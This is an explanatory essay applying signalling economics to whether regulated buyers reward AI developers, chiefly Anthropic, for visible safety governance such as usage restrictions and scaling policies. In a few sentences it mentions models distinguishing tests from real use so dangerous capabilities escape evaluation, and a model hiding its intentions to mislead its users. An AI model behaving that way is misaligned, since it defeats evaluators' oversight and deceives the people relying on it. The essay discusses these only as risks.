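# AI companies' safety commitments as market signals: do buyers pay for visible governance?

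## What would it mean for buyers to pay for an AI company's governance?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few other companies develop the large AI models that businesses use to write software, read documents and answer customers. Many of them also publish safety commitments, which are mostly voluntary promises to limit how they build, release or let others use their models. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated a risk-management framework in 2025. They add that only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into law.

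A safety commitment normally looks like a cost, since it can delay a product or turn a customer away. Some observers think it can also bring in business, especially from banks, insurers, hospitals and public bodies that answer to a regulator for the suppliers they use. The idea drew wide attention in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on the US military's use of its Claude models, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

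### The claim

Marc Fernandez, chief strategy officer at Neurologyca, said in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s dispute with US government exposes deeper rifts over AI governance* (2026) that keeping its position would be expensive for Anthropic in the short term, but "over time, that kind of reliability becomes a massive competitive advantage." David Linthicum, a cloud and AI specialist, told the same outlet that many enterprise customers want a supplier with clear values that it keeps under pressure. He thought Anthropic's stance could make it more attractive to many of them if it defines its policies clearly and applies them consistently. The Deep View's *Anthropic defies Pentagon over AI guardrails* makes a similar prediction about trust among "risk-averse but AI-hungry enterprises."

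The claim is that regulated buyers notice the refusal, take it as evidence that the company will be a reliable supplier, and care enough about that reliability to pay for it. Any one of these could be false even if the others are true. For example, a bank's technology chief might admire the refusal and still buy whichever model writes the best code.

Neither Fernandez nor Linthicum offered sales figures. The people quoted were also a somewhat lopsided group, because most of the many experts and executives SiliconANGLE contacted declined to comment on so political a matter, and those who did comment largely backed Anthropic's right to set limits.

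Other commentators drew different lessons. MedCity News' *For Anthropic, Pragmatism Is the More Trustworthy Position* (2026), a piece for health-care leaders, argues that a supplier earns more trust by balancing its values against market viability than by holding to values alone. In *First Take*, Connaughton, Karalis and colleagues (2026) at the research firm Gartner told clients to build "contractual and operational resilience", which is advice about surviving the loss of a supplier, whatever its virtues. Dion Hinchliffe of Futurum Research said in TechTarget's *What CIOs can learn from Anthropic's safety pullback* that chief information officers (CIOs) want suppliers with durable principles because enterprise AI is "a decade-long bet". But he also advised them to keep their own AI governance independent of any one supplier's stance, and a buyer that does this has less reason to pay for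 the stance.

### Who buys, and through whom

A company that wants to use Claude can sign a contract with Anthropic or buy access through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. (An S-1 is the registration statement a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public.) Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and sell competing models. 龙's Chinese-language report *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* cites a Reuters estimate that the two kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude sales through their clouds in 2025.

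Sales through cloud providers complicate any test of whether buyers pay for an AI company's governance. A hospital that already runs its records on Amazon's cloud can add Claude with little extra paperwork, so it may choose Claude more because it trusts Amazon than because it trusts Anthropic.

Anthropic's customers include regulated firms. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026) lists the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 and every company in the Fortune 10 as customers. More than 11,900 customers that spend at least $100,000 a year brought in $12 billion, or 74% of revenue, in the first half of 2026. These figures don't show why the banks buy from Anthropic, or whether they also buy from OpenAI and Google.

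Inside such a firm the CIO rarely decides alone. Kate O'Neill, a consultant, told TechTarget that the legal, security, procurement, IT and risk departments should stay involved. A security team will ask where the data goes, a lawyer will ask who is liable if the model gives a customer wrong advice, and a procurement officer will ask about the discount. A safety commitment earns money only if it resolves a concern for at least one of these people, or if the staff who want the tool can use the commitment to persuade the others.

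### Four kinds of safety commitment

The phrase "safety rules" covers promises that work in quite different ways.

Usage restrictions are contract terms or policies that forbid customers certain uses of a model. Anthropic refused to give up two, which barred mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Gartner's analysts consider such restrictions common but hard to enforce, and Gartner analyst Lydia Clougherty Jones told SiliconANGLE that companies often negotiate them without disclosing why. Hours after the government broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal and said it had secured the same core limits.

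A scaling policy restricts the developer itself by tying the safeguards it must have in place to the capabilities of its models. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, committed the company not to train more capable models without proven safety measures. On February 24, 2026, three days before its break with the Pentagon, Anthropic replaced that commitment with published roadmaps and risk reports. It argued that if responsible developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. So within one week the company held firm on its usage restrictions and loosened its scaling policy, and the claim that Anthropic "refused to relax its safety rules" is true only of the usage restrictions.

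In a withheld release, a company finishes a model but doesn't sell it, or sells it only to a few selected customers. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said the model's skill at cyberattacks made it too dangerous for public release. Two months later it publicly released Fable, a version of Mythos with guardrails. In *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) sympathizes with cynics who see such announcements as scare-mongering for marketing, though he can also believe the cautious roll-out was justified. An outsider who sees only the announcement and the later release cannot easily tell which reading is right.

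A company's corporate structure affects who makes its decisions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can generally elect a majority of the board. The founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the same document that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

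### What a buyer cannot see

The governance that matters to a buyer is how a supplier behaves when following a safety rule would hurt its business, such as whether it delays a launch when a test goes badly or reports a leak that nobody else has noticed. Buyers can see a company's published rules, its structure and any conduct that the press reports, but most of the rest happens in internal meetings.

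Buyers can judge many products, such as a restaurant meal, once they have used them. Economists call a product a credence good if its quality stays unclear even after use, as with a car repair that may not have been necessary. An AI supplier's governance is close to a pure credence good, because the failures it should prevent are rare. Suppose a careless supplier has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. A buyer who initially thinks its supplier is equally likely to be either kind then sees three years without a serious failure. A careful supplier had a 99.7% chance of producing that record and a careless one had a 97% chance, so the buyer's confidence that its supplier is careful should rise only from 50% to about 50.7%.

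Testing the model helps with ordinary errors but much less with rare, serious ones. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Anthropic admits that its own ability to measure how well its models are aligned, roughly whether they pursue the aims their developers intend, "may decline" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A bank's procurement team is unlikely to measure this better from outside.

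### Four ways of paying

A governance premium is any extra price, sales or customer retention that a supplier gains because buyers value its governance. It can take four forms, and each would produce different evidence.

In the most literal sense, buyers pay for governance when they pay a higher price for it. To measure this, a researcher would compare what similar buyers actually pay for models of similar ability from suppliers with different reputations. List prices are a poor guide because large customers can get discounts. Anthropic, for example, offers them cheaper tokens (the small units of text by which suppliers bill) in return for multi-year deals with a minimum spend (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The researcher would need the negotiated rates and would also have to separate a premium for governance from a premium for a better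 model, which is hard when the leading models overtake one another every few months.

Buyers might instead pay the same price and choose the trusted supplier more often. This would show up in win rates, which measure the share of contracts a supplier won out of those it competed for, especially if the records also show whom it competed against and the reasons buyers gave. Customer counts are a weak substitute because they rise for everyone in a growing market. A better test would compare regulated with unregulated buyers before and after the refusal. If Anthropic's win rate went from 40% to 50% among banks and from 40% to 48% among software firms, most of the gain among banks would probably come from something both groups liked, such as a stronger model. Governance could explain the other two percentage points, or a little more if software firms also care about it.

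Visible governance can also speed up sales, a benefit that is easy to overlook. A regulated firm may spend months on security, legal and risk reviews before it signs, so a supplier whose answers satisfy the reviewers sooner gets its revenue sooner. On a contract worth $1 million a year, saving two months is worth about $167,000, even if the supplier would have won the contract anyway at the same price. Measuring this effect requires the dates of first contact, review and signature, which are in suppliers' sales records and buyers' procurement files.

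The last form is retention, for which Anthropic has published a figure. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives its net revenue retention as about 900% at the end of September 2026. This measure usually divides what the customers of a year ago spend now by what they spent then, so the group as a whole was spending roughly nine times as much. It is a poor measure of loyalty, because if customers who made up a tenth of the old revenue had left and the rest had increased their spending tenfold, the result would still be 900% (0.9 × 10). The share of customers who left, broken down by industry and compared with the same share for OpenAI and Google, would be far more useful.

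Kahn finds that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, so departures ought to be informative. But a customer may stay because leaving is a nuisance. Gartner analysts quoted by SiliconANGLE compare a forced change of model to requalifying the whole system that depends on it.

All four effects can also work in reverse. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protections, which would in effect be a price cut. Companies list whatever might go wrong in such filings, so the warning isn't evidence that customers did any of this. But a test of the claim has to look for losses as well as gains.

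### Whose safety?

"Safe" has two meanings in this debate. Buyer safety means protecting the customer that signs the contract from wrong answers, leaked data and outages. Third-party safety means protecting everyone else from criminals who misuse a model, or from a catastrophe that a model causes or contributes to.

There is little doubt that businesses want the first. Yen (2026), in *Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI*, surveyed 123 senior managers and found worries about data leaks and almost no tolerance for errors in finance, legal work and compliance. The sample is small and Yen invests in companies that sell to such managers, but the finding is unsurprising. A reputation for safety does not seem to have eased the worries about data. The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* describes many enterprises as wary of trusting the major model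 developers, including Anthropic.

Buyers are much less certain to pay for safety that protects third parties. If a model helps someone build a weapon, the public bears most of the harm, and a bank that licensed the same model for its call centre bears very little of it. The bank's choice of supplier also barely changes the chance of this happening. The bank could care about preventing catastrophe and still see no business reason to pay extra. Some buyers may do so on principle. Jerry Shu, co-founder of Daylit, told TechTarget that the dispute lets enterprises choose models that match their values.

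The two kinds of safety sometimes conflict. To catch misuse, a supplier needs to examine what customers send to its models, but many regulated buyers want zero data retention, meaning the supplier keeps no copy of their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a compromise, developed with more than 100 customers, in which the data stays in cloud storage the customer controls.

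They also overlap. Monitoring of that sort can protect an employer by exposing a thief who is using an employee's stolen login. In a sales sheet for businesses, Anthropic argues that research on preventing catastrophe serves customers too, because a model that had learned to hide its intentions might mislead the company using it. The argument is reasonable, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in making it. A weakness that endangers third parties can also cause buyers to lose service. Thompson recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, apparently because the government had learned of a way around one model's guardrails, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers.

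The restrictions at the centre of the Pentagon dispute, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, almost entirely concern third-party safety. A hospital has no plans for either, and the restrictions don't make its discharge letters more accurate or protect its patients' privacy. If the hospital rewards Anthropic for refusing to drop them, it does so because it expects that a company that gave up revenue to keep one written promise will also keep the promises in the hospital's contract.

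## When does refusing to relax a safety rule tell buyers anything?

A hospital that treats Anthropic's refusal to relax a safety rule as evidence of how the company will handle the hospital's own contract is using a visible action to judge reliability it can't observe. Economists call such an action a signal. How much the hospital learns from it depends on which other suppliers would have done the same. If an unreliable supplier would also have refused, the refusal doesn't help the hospital distinguish reliable suppliers from unreliable ones.

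### Hidden quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how badly a market can work when only the sellers know the quality of what they sell. His example is used cars. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer. Every car is worth more to the buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars of quality 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer has quality 0.5 and is worth only 0.75 to a buyer. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them. At any price p, the average quality on offer is at most p/2, which is worth at most 3p/4 to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

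In a less drastic AI example with invented numbers, a bank would pay $1.2 million a year for a model from a careful supplier and $800,000 for one from a careless supplier, and half of all suppliers are careful. If the bank can't tell them apart, it will pay at most $1 million. A careful supplier whose costs are $1.1 million then loses at least $100,000 on each contract, so it has to leave the market or stop being careful. An AI company can stop being careful fairly easily because it decides each year how much to spend on governance, whereas the owner of a bad car can't choose the car's quality.

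The market for AI models has not collapsed, because buyers can judge much of what they pay for, such as how well a model writes code. But suppliers may skimp on the part buyers cannot judge. Akerlof adds that when buyers judge sellers by their average quality, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the whole group. A developer with a clean record makes people a little more willing to trust AI suppliers in general, including its rivals.

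"The Market for 'Lemons'" lists several institutions that help when buyers can't judge quality before they buy. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again, and a licence certifies a minimum level of skill. All three are weak for AI governance. A guarantee works only if both sides can recognise a failure, customers can't retaliate for a problem they never notice, and few jurisdictions have put developers' safety practices into law. A careful supplier therefore has a reason to look for a visible action that a careless one wouldn't copy.

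### The separating condition

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when an action can reveal a quality that others cannot observe. In his example, an employer cannot tell which workers produce 1 and which produce 2. Education adds nothing to output, but y units of it cost a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* units and 1 to everyone else.

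Reaching education level y\* raises any worker's pay by 1. The less productive worker would have to spend y\* to reach it, so he doesn't study if y\* is above 1. The more productive worker would spend only y\*/2, so he studies if y\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is then correct, even though education didn't make them more productive.

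The same reasoning applies to a safety rule. Let P be the premium, meaning all the extra profit a supplier earns because buyers take its refusal as a mark of reliability. Let c_K be the cost of refusing for a firm that keeps its rules, and c_D the cost for a firm that will drop them when they become inconvenient. The refusal separates the two kinds of firm when

c_K ≤ P ≤ c_D.

The left half makes refusing worthwhile for the reliable firm, and the right half makes it not worthwhile for the unreliable one. Economists call this a separating outcome. In a pooling outcome, both kinds of firm act alike, and buyers learn nothing from the action.

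Suppose c_K is $200 million and c_D is $600 million, both invented figures. The table shows the outcome under three premiums.

| Premium | Reliable firm's gain from refusing | Unreliable firm's gain from refusing | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | –$100 million | –$500 million | Neither |
| $400 million | $200 million | –$200 million | Only the reliable firm |
| $700 million | $500 million | $100 million | Both |

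At a premium of $700 million, unreliable firms refuse too, so a refusal no longer tells buyers anything. This assumes that buyers keep paying the full premium anyway. Suppose instead that half of all suppliers are reliable and that buyers pay in proportion to their confidence, up to $700 million when they are certain. If every firm refuses, buyers who see a refusal are only 50% confident, and the premium falls to $350 million, less than the $600 million that refusing costs an unreliable firm. If no unreliable firm refuses, the premium returns to $700 million and refusing becomes profitable for them again. The market settles where one in six unreliable firms refuses. Buyers who see a refusal are then about 86% confident and pay $600 million, which equals the unreliable firm's cost. Every firm refuses, and buyers learn nothing, only if the premium at full confidence is at least $1.2 billion.

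Even the blurred refusal is fairly good evidence. By comparison, three years without a serious failure raised the buyer's estimate in the earlier example only from 50% to 50.7%.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, describes the same erosion as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Her example is the story of a colonial government in India that paid a bounty for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them.

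Spence found another kind of pooling that may be closer to what has happened with written safety policies. If employers assume that anyone without a degree is unproductive, everyone may get one, and the degree becomes a stable requirement that conveys no information. Now that a dozen AI companies publish risk-management frameworks, a large developer without one would look odd, but a buyer can't conclude much from a developer having one.

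He also points out that a difference in cost is necessary for a signal to work but not sufficient. If workers can buy only one unit of education or three, neither amount separates the more productive from the less productive. One unit is cheap enough for the less productive to buy too, and three units cost the more productive 1.5, which is more than the pay rise of 1. Refusing to relax a safety rule can fail as a signal in the same two ways, because the company doesn't choose how hard its customer will push. Any firm can refuse when only a trivial contract is at stake. If the penalty threatens the company's survival, even a reliable firm may give in, so buyers would be wrong to treat that as proof of unreliability.

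### Why would refusing cost a reliable firm less?

Both firms lose the same contract, so the $400 million gap in the example must come from other differences between them. These can include psychic costs, which Spence counts along with money. Suppose that refusing forfeits $600 million of profit for either firm, and that the unreliable firm gets nothing in return. At the reliable firm, giving in would have driven out researchers who joined because of the rules, at a cost of $150 million in recruitment and lost work. Its founders would give up another $150 million to avoid breaking their word. The firm also expects to keep customers' trust longer than a firm that will eventually be caught, which is worth another $100 million. Subtracting these amounts from $600 million leaves the reliable firm with a net cost of $200 million.

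Each of these items is open to doubt. Cynical managers with idealistic staff would save the same $150 million on recruitment, so a low cost might reflect the employees' values rather than the managers'. Buyers may not mind, as long as the employees stay and would also object if the company broke a promise to a customer. Outsiders can't observe the founders' feelings, which matter only while the founders remain in charge.

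Patell and Guest (2026) call this last difficulty the type shift problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which is about how the United States could reassure other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The same problem applies to AI suppliers. Standard signalling models assume that the sender's character stays fixed, but leaders are replaced and people change their minds. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a supplier changes so much that its old refusal is no longer evidence about it. After three years, an ordinary term for an enterprise contract, there is only a 51% chance that the supplier hasn't changed in this way, and the buyer's confidence should have fallen from 86% to about 68%.

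Some companies may also have less to lose by refusing than others, for reasons unrelated to reliability. When a developer with hardly any government business defies a defence ministry, its refusal shows mainly that it had little to lose. Buyers therefore need to know what each company put at risk by refusing.

Buyers also need to know how much the company expected to lose when it refused. If its executives thought the government would back down, a heavy penalty afterwards shows that they misjudged the government, not that they were willing to accept such a loss. Continuing to refuse once the penalty is clear is better evidence of that willingness, provided that the company could still reverse its decision and would regain the business by doing so.

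### Words without costs

Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make and binds nobody. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that it can still carry some information if the speaker's interests are close enough to the listener's.

In a version of their model for AI, a supplier's governance deserves a score between 0 and 100. Every score is equally likely beforehand, and only the supplier knows the true one. The supplier wants the buyer to overestimate the score by 10 points. If it could name any number, it would add 10 and the buyer would learn to subtract 10, so exact claims are useless. The supplier can credibly send at most two messages, "below 30" and "above 30", which the buyer takes to mean about 15 and about 65. A supplier with a score of 20 wants the buyer to think 30, and since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, it honestly says "below 30". If the supplier wants an estimate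 25 or more points too high, the buyer should ignore everything it says.

A supplier bidding for a contract usually wants to seem as reliable as possible, whatever the truth is, so buyers learn very little from its general assurances about safety. It may be more truthful about specific weaknesses, such as a model misreading certain scans, because a hospital that discovered the problem after buying would cancel the contract or sue.

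Some promises are informative because outsiders can check them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reviews such pledges one by one. It credits Anthropic with publishing its models' intended uses and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. It found no evidence that Anthropic had empowered its trust and safety team or shared information with other companies as promised. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report, but an internal team's standing is hard to check, so missing evidence is a weak sign that the company broke its promise about the team.

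### Reputation as a bond

Spence built his model for job seekers, who enter the market too rarely to invest in a reputation for honest signalling. The leading AI developers are few and well known, and they are in the market every day, so a theory of reputation should fit them better.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will keep a promise that no court enforces. Customers can punish it only by taking their business elsewhere, and this hurts only if their business was profitable. So the price has to exceed the costs the firm could avoid by not producing, and by enough that the future profit it would lose is worth more today than the gain from cheating. If the firm earns an extra m dollars a year from customers who trust it, discounts the future at a rate r and could gain G by cheating, it keeps its promise when

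m / r > G.

If a firm's reputation for keeping its safety promises earns it an extra $50 million a year, that reputation is worth $500 million at a discount rate of 10%. The firm would lose that sum by breaking a promise, so it won't break one to gain $200 million.

Such a bond works only if customers find out about a breach. If there is a 20% chance that they do, the expected loss is $100 million and cheating is profitable. The premium would have to exceed $100 million a year to keep the firm honest. This is a serious weakness for governance, since most of it happens out of customers' sight. The bond also shrinks if the firm doubts its own future. With an added 30% chance each year that a rival's better model takes the business anyway, a premium of $50 million a year is worth only about $125 million today, which is also less than the gain from cheating.

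Patell and Guest warn that a promise credible at today's stakes may not hold when a company could gain far more by breaking it. A reputation worth $500 million probably won't stop a company from abandoning a safety rule that blocks a $5 billion product.

In Klein and Leffler's model, the premium gives a firm a reason to be reliable, because a supplier with a profitable relationship has something to lose, whereas in Spence's it rewards reliability the firm already has. A buyer could therefore sensibly pay more even if it thought every AI company equally cynical. Klein and Leffler also conclude that advertising is a good sign, because a firm that breaks its promises gets less back from the money it has spent on its brand. By that logic, a developer that has built its brand on safety has more to lose than one that never mentions the subject, at least from breaches that people notice.

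In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model a similar threat among the developers themselves. Two developers race for a prize. Working safely costs money and takes longer, while working unsafely risks a disaster in which the developer loses everything. When unsafe work is one and a half times as fast and the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, safe work would be better for the group, but unsafe work prevails. The model then lets developers pledge to work safely, though they can pledge and still cut corners. Pledges backed by sanctions led to good outcomes in all the short races they considered.

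In this model, a developer that punishes a cheat can also slow itself down, so some developers keep their own pledges and leave the punishing to others. Customers face the same temptation, because a bank that drops a supplier for breaking its word must pay to rebuild its systems, while every other customer benefits when the supplier learns to keep its word.

### Types of costly signal

A costly signal is informative because sending it costs more for those who lack the quality it conveys. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the term more loosely. There it means statements and actions that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if the sender backed down. The paper distinguishes four types, mostly by when the sender incurs the cost.

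A company ties its hands when it makes a public promise and faces a penalty only if it breaks it. Usage restrictions and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are both promises of this kind. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that going back is impossible or significantly costly. By that definition, a policy that the company can rewrite is a fairly weak commitment. *Silent Revision* (2026) records that under Anthropic's rewritten scaling policy, a promised delay lasts only while the company believes it has a significant lead. A company probably loses less by openly revising a promise than by being caught breaking it.

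A developer pays sunk costs at the start, whatever happens later, for example by building an expensive facility to test its models. Any rich company can build one and then ignore the results. Installment costs come due over time, and CSET's examples include sustained verification of AI systems. Buyers can learn more from installment costs because they can see whether the company keeps paying.

A sender pays reducible costs up front but can earn them back, depending on how it behaves. CSET's examples include investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect. This type of cost comes closest to Spence's condition because a developer recovers some of the money if it uses the research to find faults early, but not if it commissioned the research for show.

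A refusal like Anthropic's combines two types of costly signal. The company tied its hands by publishing the restrictions, and keeping to them after the government objected became an installment cost, because the company forgoes the government's business for as long as the dispute lasts.

CSET's example of an installment cost in the AI industry is Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back Claude until another developer had released a similarly capable product. According to CSET, the delay showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off, and it made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible because the company gave up potential revenue. CSET considers the delay a more successful signal than the system card OpenAI published with GPT-4, which described the model's risks and testing. Toner, a co-author, sat on OpenAI's board at the time,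 which made the comparison awkward to publish.

CSET also states that Anthropic delayed the model to promote industry norms, not to win a larger market share later. The delay can't show that this was the motive, since Anthropic could also have held the model back because it wasn't ready for customers or because the company hoped a reputation for caution would eventually help it commercially. Rosenstock writes that intentions "are not the sorts of things that can be detected."

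The withheld release of Mythos Preview raises the same difficulty with more money at stake. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, recounts that when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it gave selected partners access so that they could prepare their defences. In *The Compute Confession*, published the same day, Pouladian (2026) argued that the real constraint was hardware and that Anthropic could not afford to run the model widely. If he was right, holding it back cost Anthropic very little, and any developer short of chips could have sent the same signal. Pouladian was writing in a newsletter as an outside commentator, but a buyer who wants to learn from a delay has to rule out this sort of explanation first. For JPMorgan Chase, one of the partners, the restricted release meant privileged access.

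Rosenstock's broader objection is that explicit commitments are only one kind of signal. Anything a company visibly does or fails to do can inform people about it, whether or not the company meant it to. She thinks it may be more useful to ask how trustworthy a developer is in general than how to make its promises credible. Everyone would like the benefit of having made a promise without having to follow through, so a focus on promises encourages companies to make ones they won't keep.

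She prefers signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle must be agile to leap high in front of a predator, but a harmless frog can have the bright colours of a poisonous one. A supplier's ordinary conduct is sometimes hard to fake too. If it tells customers within hours about a data leak they would never have discovered, it must have staff who noticed the leak and managers who let them report it. A company without such staff and managers could still easily publish a page about its commitment to transparency.

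### Two readings of a refusal

Even a refusal that passes Spence's test doesn't establish which trait sets the supplier apart. Buyers can conclude that the supplier keeps its word under pressure, but also that it refuses customers and might one day refuse them. Both can be true of the same company, and how much each matters depends on what the buyer wants to do with the model.

In another example with invented numbers, the refusal raises a hospital's confidence that the supplier will honour the data terms in its contract from 80% to 90%. Broken terms would cost the hospital $5 million, so the added confidence is worth $500,000. The refusal also raises the chance that the supplier will block something the hospital needs from 1% to 3%. Replacing the model would cost $10 million, so the added risk is an expected loss of $200,000. The hospital should be willing to pay up to $300,000 more than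 before. For a company that makes military drones, the same refusal might raise the chance of a blocked use from 5% to 40%, an expected loss of $3.5 million at the same replacement cost. That is more than the $500,000 it also gains on data, so it should look for another supplier.

The US government has acted on the second reading. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that a national security directive on 5 June 2026 instructed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Some policy experts took this as a response to the legal battle between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The directive makes sense for a buyer that wants no limits, but it is not evidence of whether Anthropic keeps its contracts.

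Most regulated buyers don't plan to do anything the restrictions forbid, and they could read the restrictions before they signed. A supplier's refusal to relax an existing rule is poor evidence that it will add new ones, and it may even reassure buyers who want the terms to stay the same.

Some buyers have more reason to worry. With its Fable 5 model in June 2026, Anthropic announced that requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on another's outputs) would automatically go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to the announcement, quoted in the critical commentary *“Trust Us” Is Not a Control Surface*, the company tells users when this happens, and more than 95% of sessions are unaffected. A drug company or a bank's security team is more likely to be affected than a call centre. For such buyers, the second reading rests mainly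 on product rules that affect their own work and only slightly on the Pentagon dispute.

The first reading also has a weakness. Anthropic refused the Pentagon publicly, and giving in would have been just as public. A hospital's contract is private, so if the supplier kept patient data longer than agreed, perhaps nobody would find out. A company that keeps its promises only when people are watching would have refused the Pentagon too. Spence notes in a footnote that the cost of a signal can be correlated with one kind of ability and not with another. Refusing to allow autonomous weapons may reflect strong convictions about war but have little to do with care over data retention.

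Anthropic loosened its scaling policy in the same week, which also counts against the idea that it keeps every promise whatever the consequences. The change fits better with a company that treats a few rules as fixed and the others as open to revision. A buyer would then want to know whether its own terms are among the fixed ones.

How much weight a buyer should give the refusal depends on what else it knows about the supplier. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) extends Spence's model to employers who have some direct but imperfect information about workers. Some good workers then skip the signal, and the better-informed employers hire them. A large bank resembles those employers if it can question a supplier's engineers and negotiate the right to inspect its controls. It should rely mostly on what it finds and give only modest weight to a dispute over weapons. Nor should it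 penalize a rival supplier for never having publicly refused, since a reliable supplier may never have faced such a demand or may have dealt with it privately. A small clinic without that access has more use for a public signal, but is less able to work out what the company gave up by refusing and why it refused.

### Signals meant for someone else

Buyers are only one audience for a public refusal. Employees may work harder for a company they are proud of, voters may press politicians to support it, and investors may see a distinctive brand. CSET notes that not all signals are intentional, and Rosenstock notes that the same signal can mean different things to different people.

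Spence says in another footnote that education may bring status as well as higher pay, and that such returns should be counted with the wage. Suppose buyers pay the $400 million premium that separated the two firms in the example, and refusing also brings either firm $450 million through easier recruitment, public goodwill and cheaper capital. Buyers can then no longer learn anything from a refusal, because the total reward of $850 million exceeds the unreliable firm's cost of $600 million and both firms refuse.

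This needn't happen if the other audiences reward only the reliable firm. Investors and voters mostly see what buyers see, so they will probably reward both firms. Employees know much more because they sit in the meetings where a company decides whether to delay a launch, and a public stand that doesn't match what they see at work may not impress them. If refusing helps a company recruit and keep staff only when its employees believe in the refusal, that benefit widens the gap between c_K and c_D and makes the signal stronger.

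Suppose a supplier privately turns down a large customer's request to loosen a safety rule and loses the account. Because no voter or investor rewards the refusal, it is good evidence of how the company behaves when keeping a rule is expensive. But other buyers won't know about it unless the supplier tells them, and then they have to take its word.

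## Why would a regulated buyer pay for a safer supplier, and how much could the supplier charge?

A bank remains responsible for work it hands to an AI supplier. If the supplier's model gives customers unlawful advice or leaks their account histories, the bank has to answer to its regulator, so it has a financial reason to prefer a supplier whose models make fewer mistakes. The bank also has to collect evidence about its suppliers, and a supplier that provides good evidence saves it work. How much the supplier can charge for these savings depends on the bank's alternatives and on whether the bank can tell that the savings are real.

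### What regulators expect of buyers

The main US text for banks is the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which three regulators issued in 2023: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It lists 14 matters that a bank typically investigates before choosing a supplier, such as the supplier's finances and information security, and 17 that it typically considers when negotiating the contract. The guidance isn't binding, but banks have a legal duty to operate safely, and hiring a supplier doesn't reduce that duty.

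The agencies give little weight to a supplier's reputation. They say that even a bank that knows a supplier well should investigate whether the supplier can do the specific task. They also suggest that the bank check whether the claims on the supplier's website and in its marketing are accurate, which would include any published safety commitment.

If a supplier won't share information or allow visits, the bank should record the gap and then find other evidence, add its own controls or consider a different supplier. Suppose the extra controls would require two employees who cost $150,000 a year each. A supplier that opens its records and makes those controls unnecessary is worth up to $300,000 a year more to the bank.

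These expectations may soon loosen. In September 2026 the agencies proposed a replacement, summarised in Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The new guidance would drop the long lists and focus on relationships whose disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of the law or material financial harm. A bank could decide that a supplier's other strengths make up for information the supplier won't share, and examiners would consider the bank's "reasonable judgment". The bank would remain liable for what its suppliers do. The agencies are taking comments until December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), and the 2023 guidance remains in place until they finish.

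A record of keeping promises under pressure might count as one of those other strengths, so reputation could matter slightly more under the proposal. The proposal could also reduce the demand for evidence of any kind, since a bank would have less reason to investigate the supplier of a low-risk chatbot.

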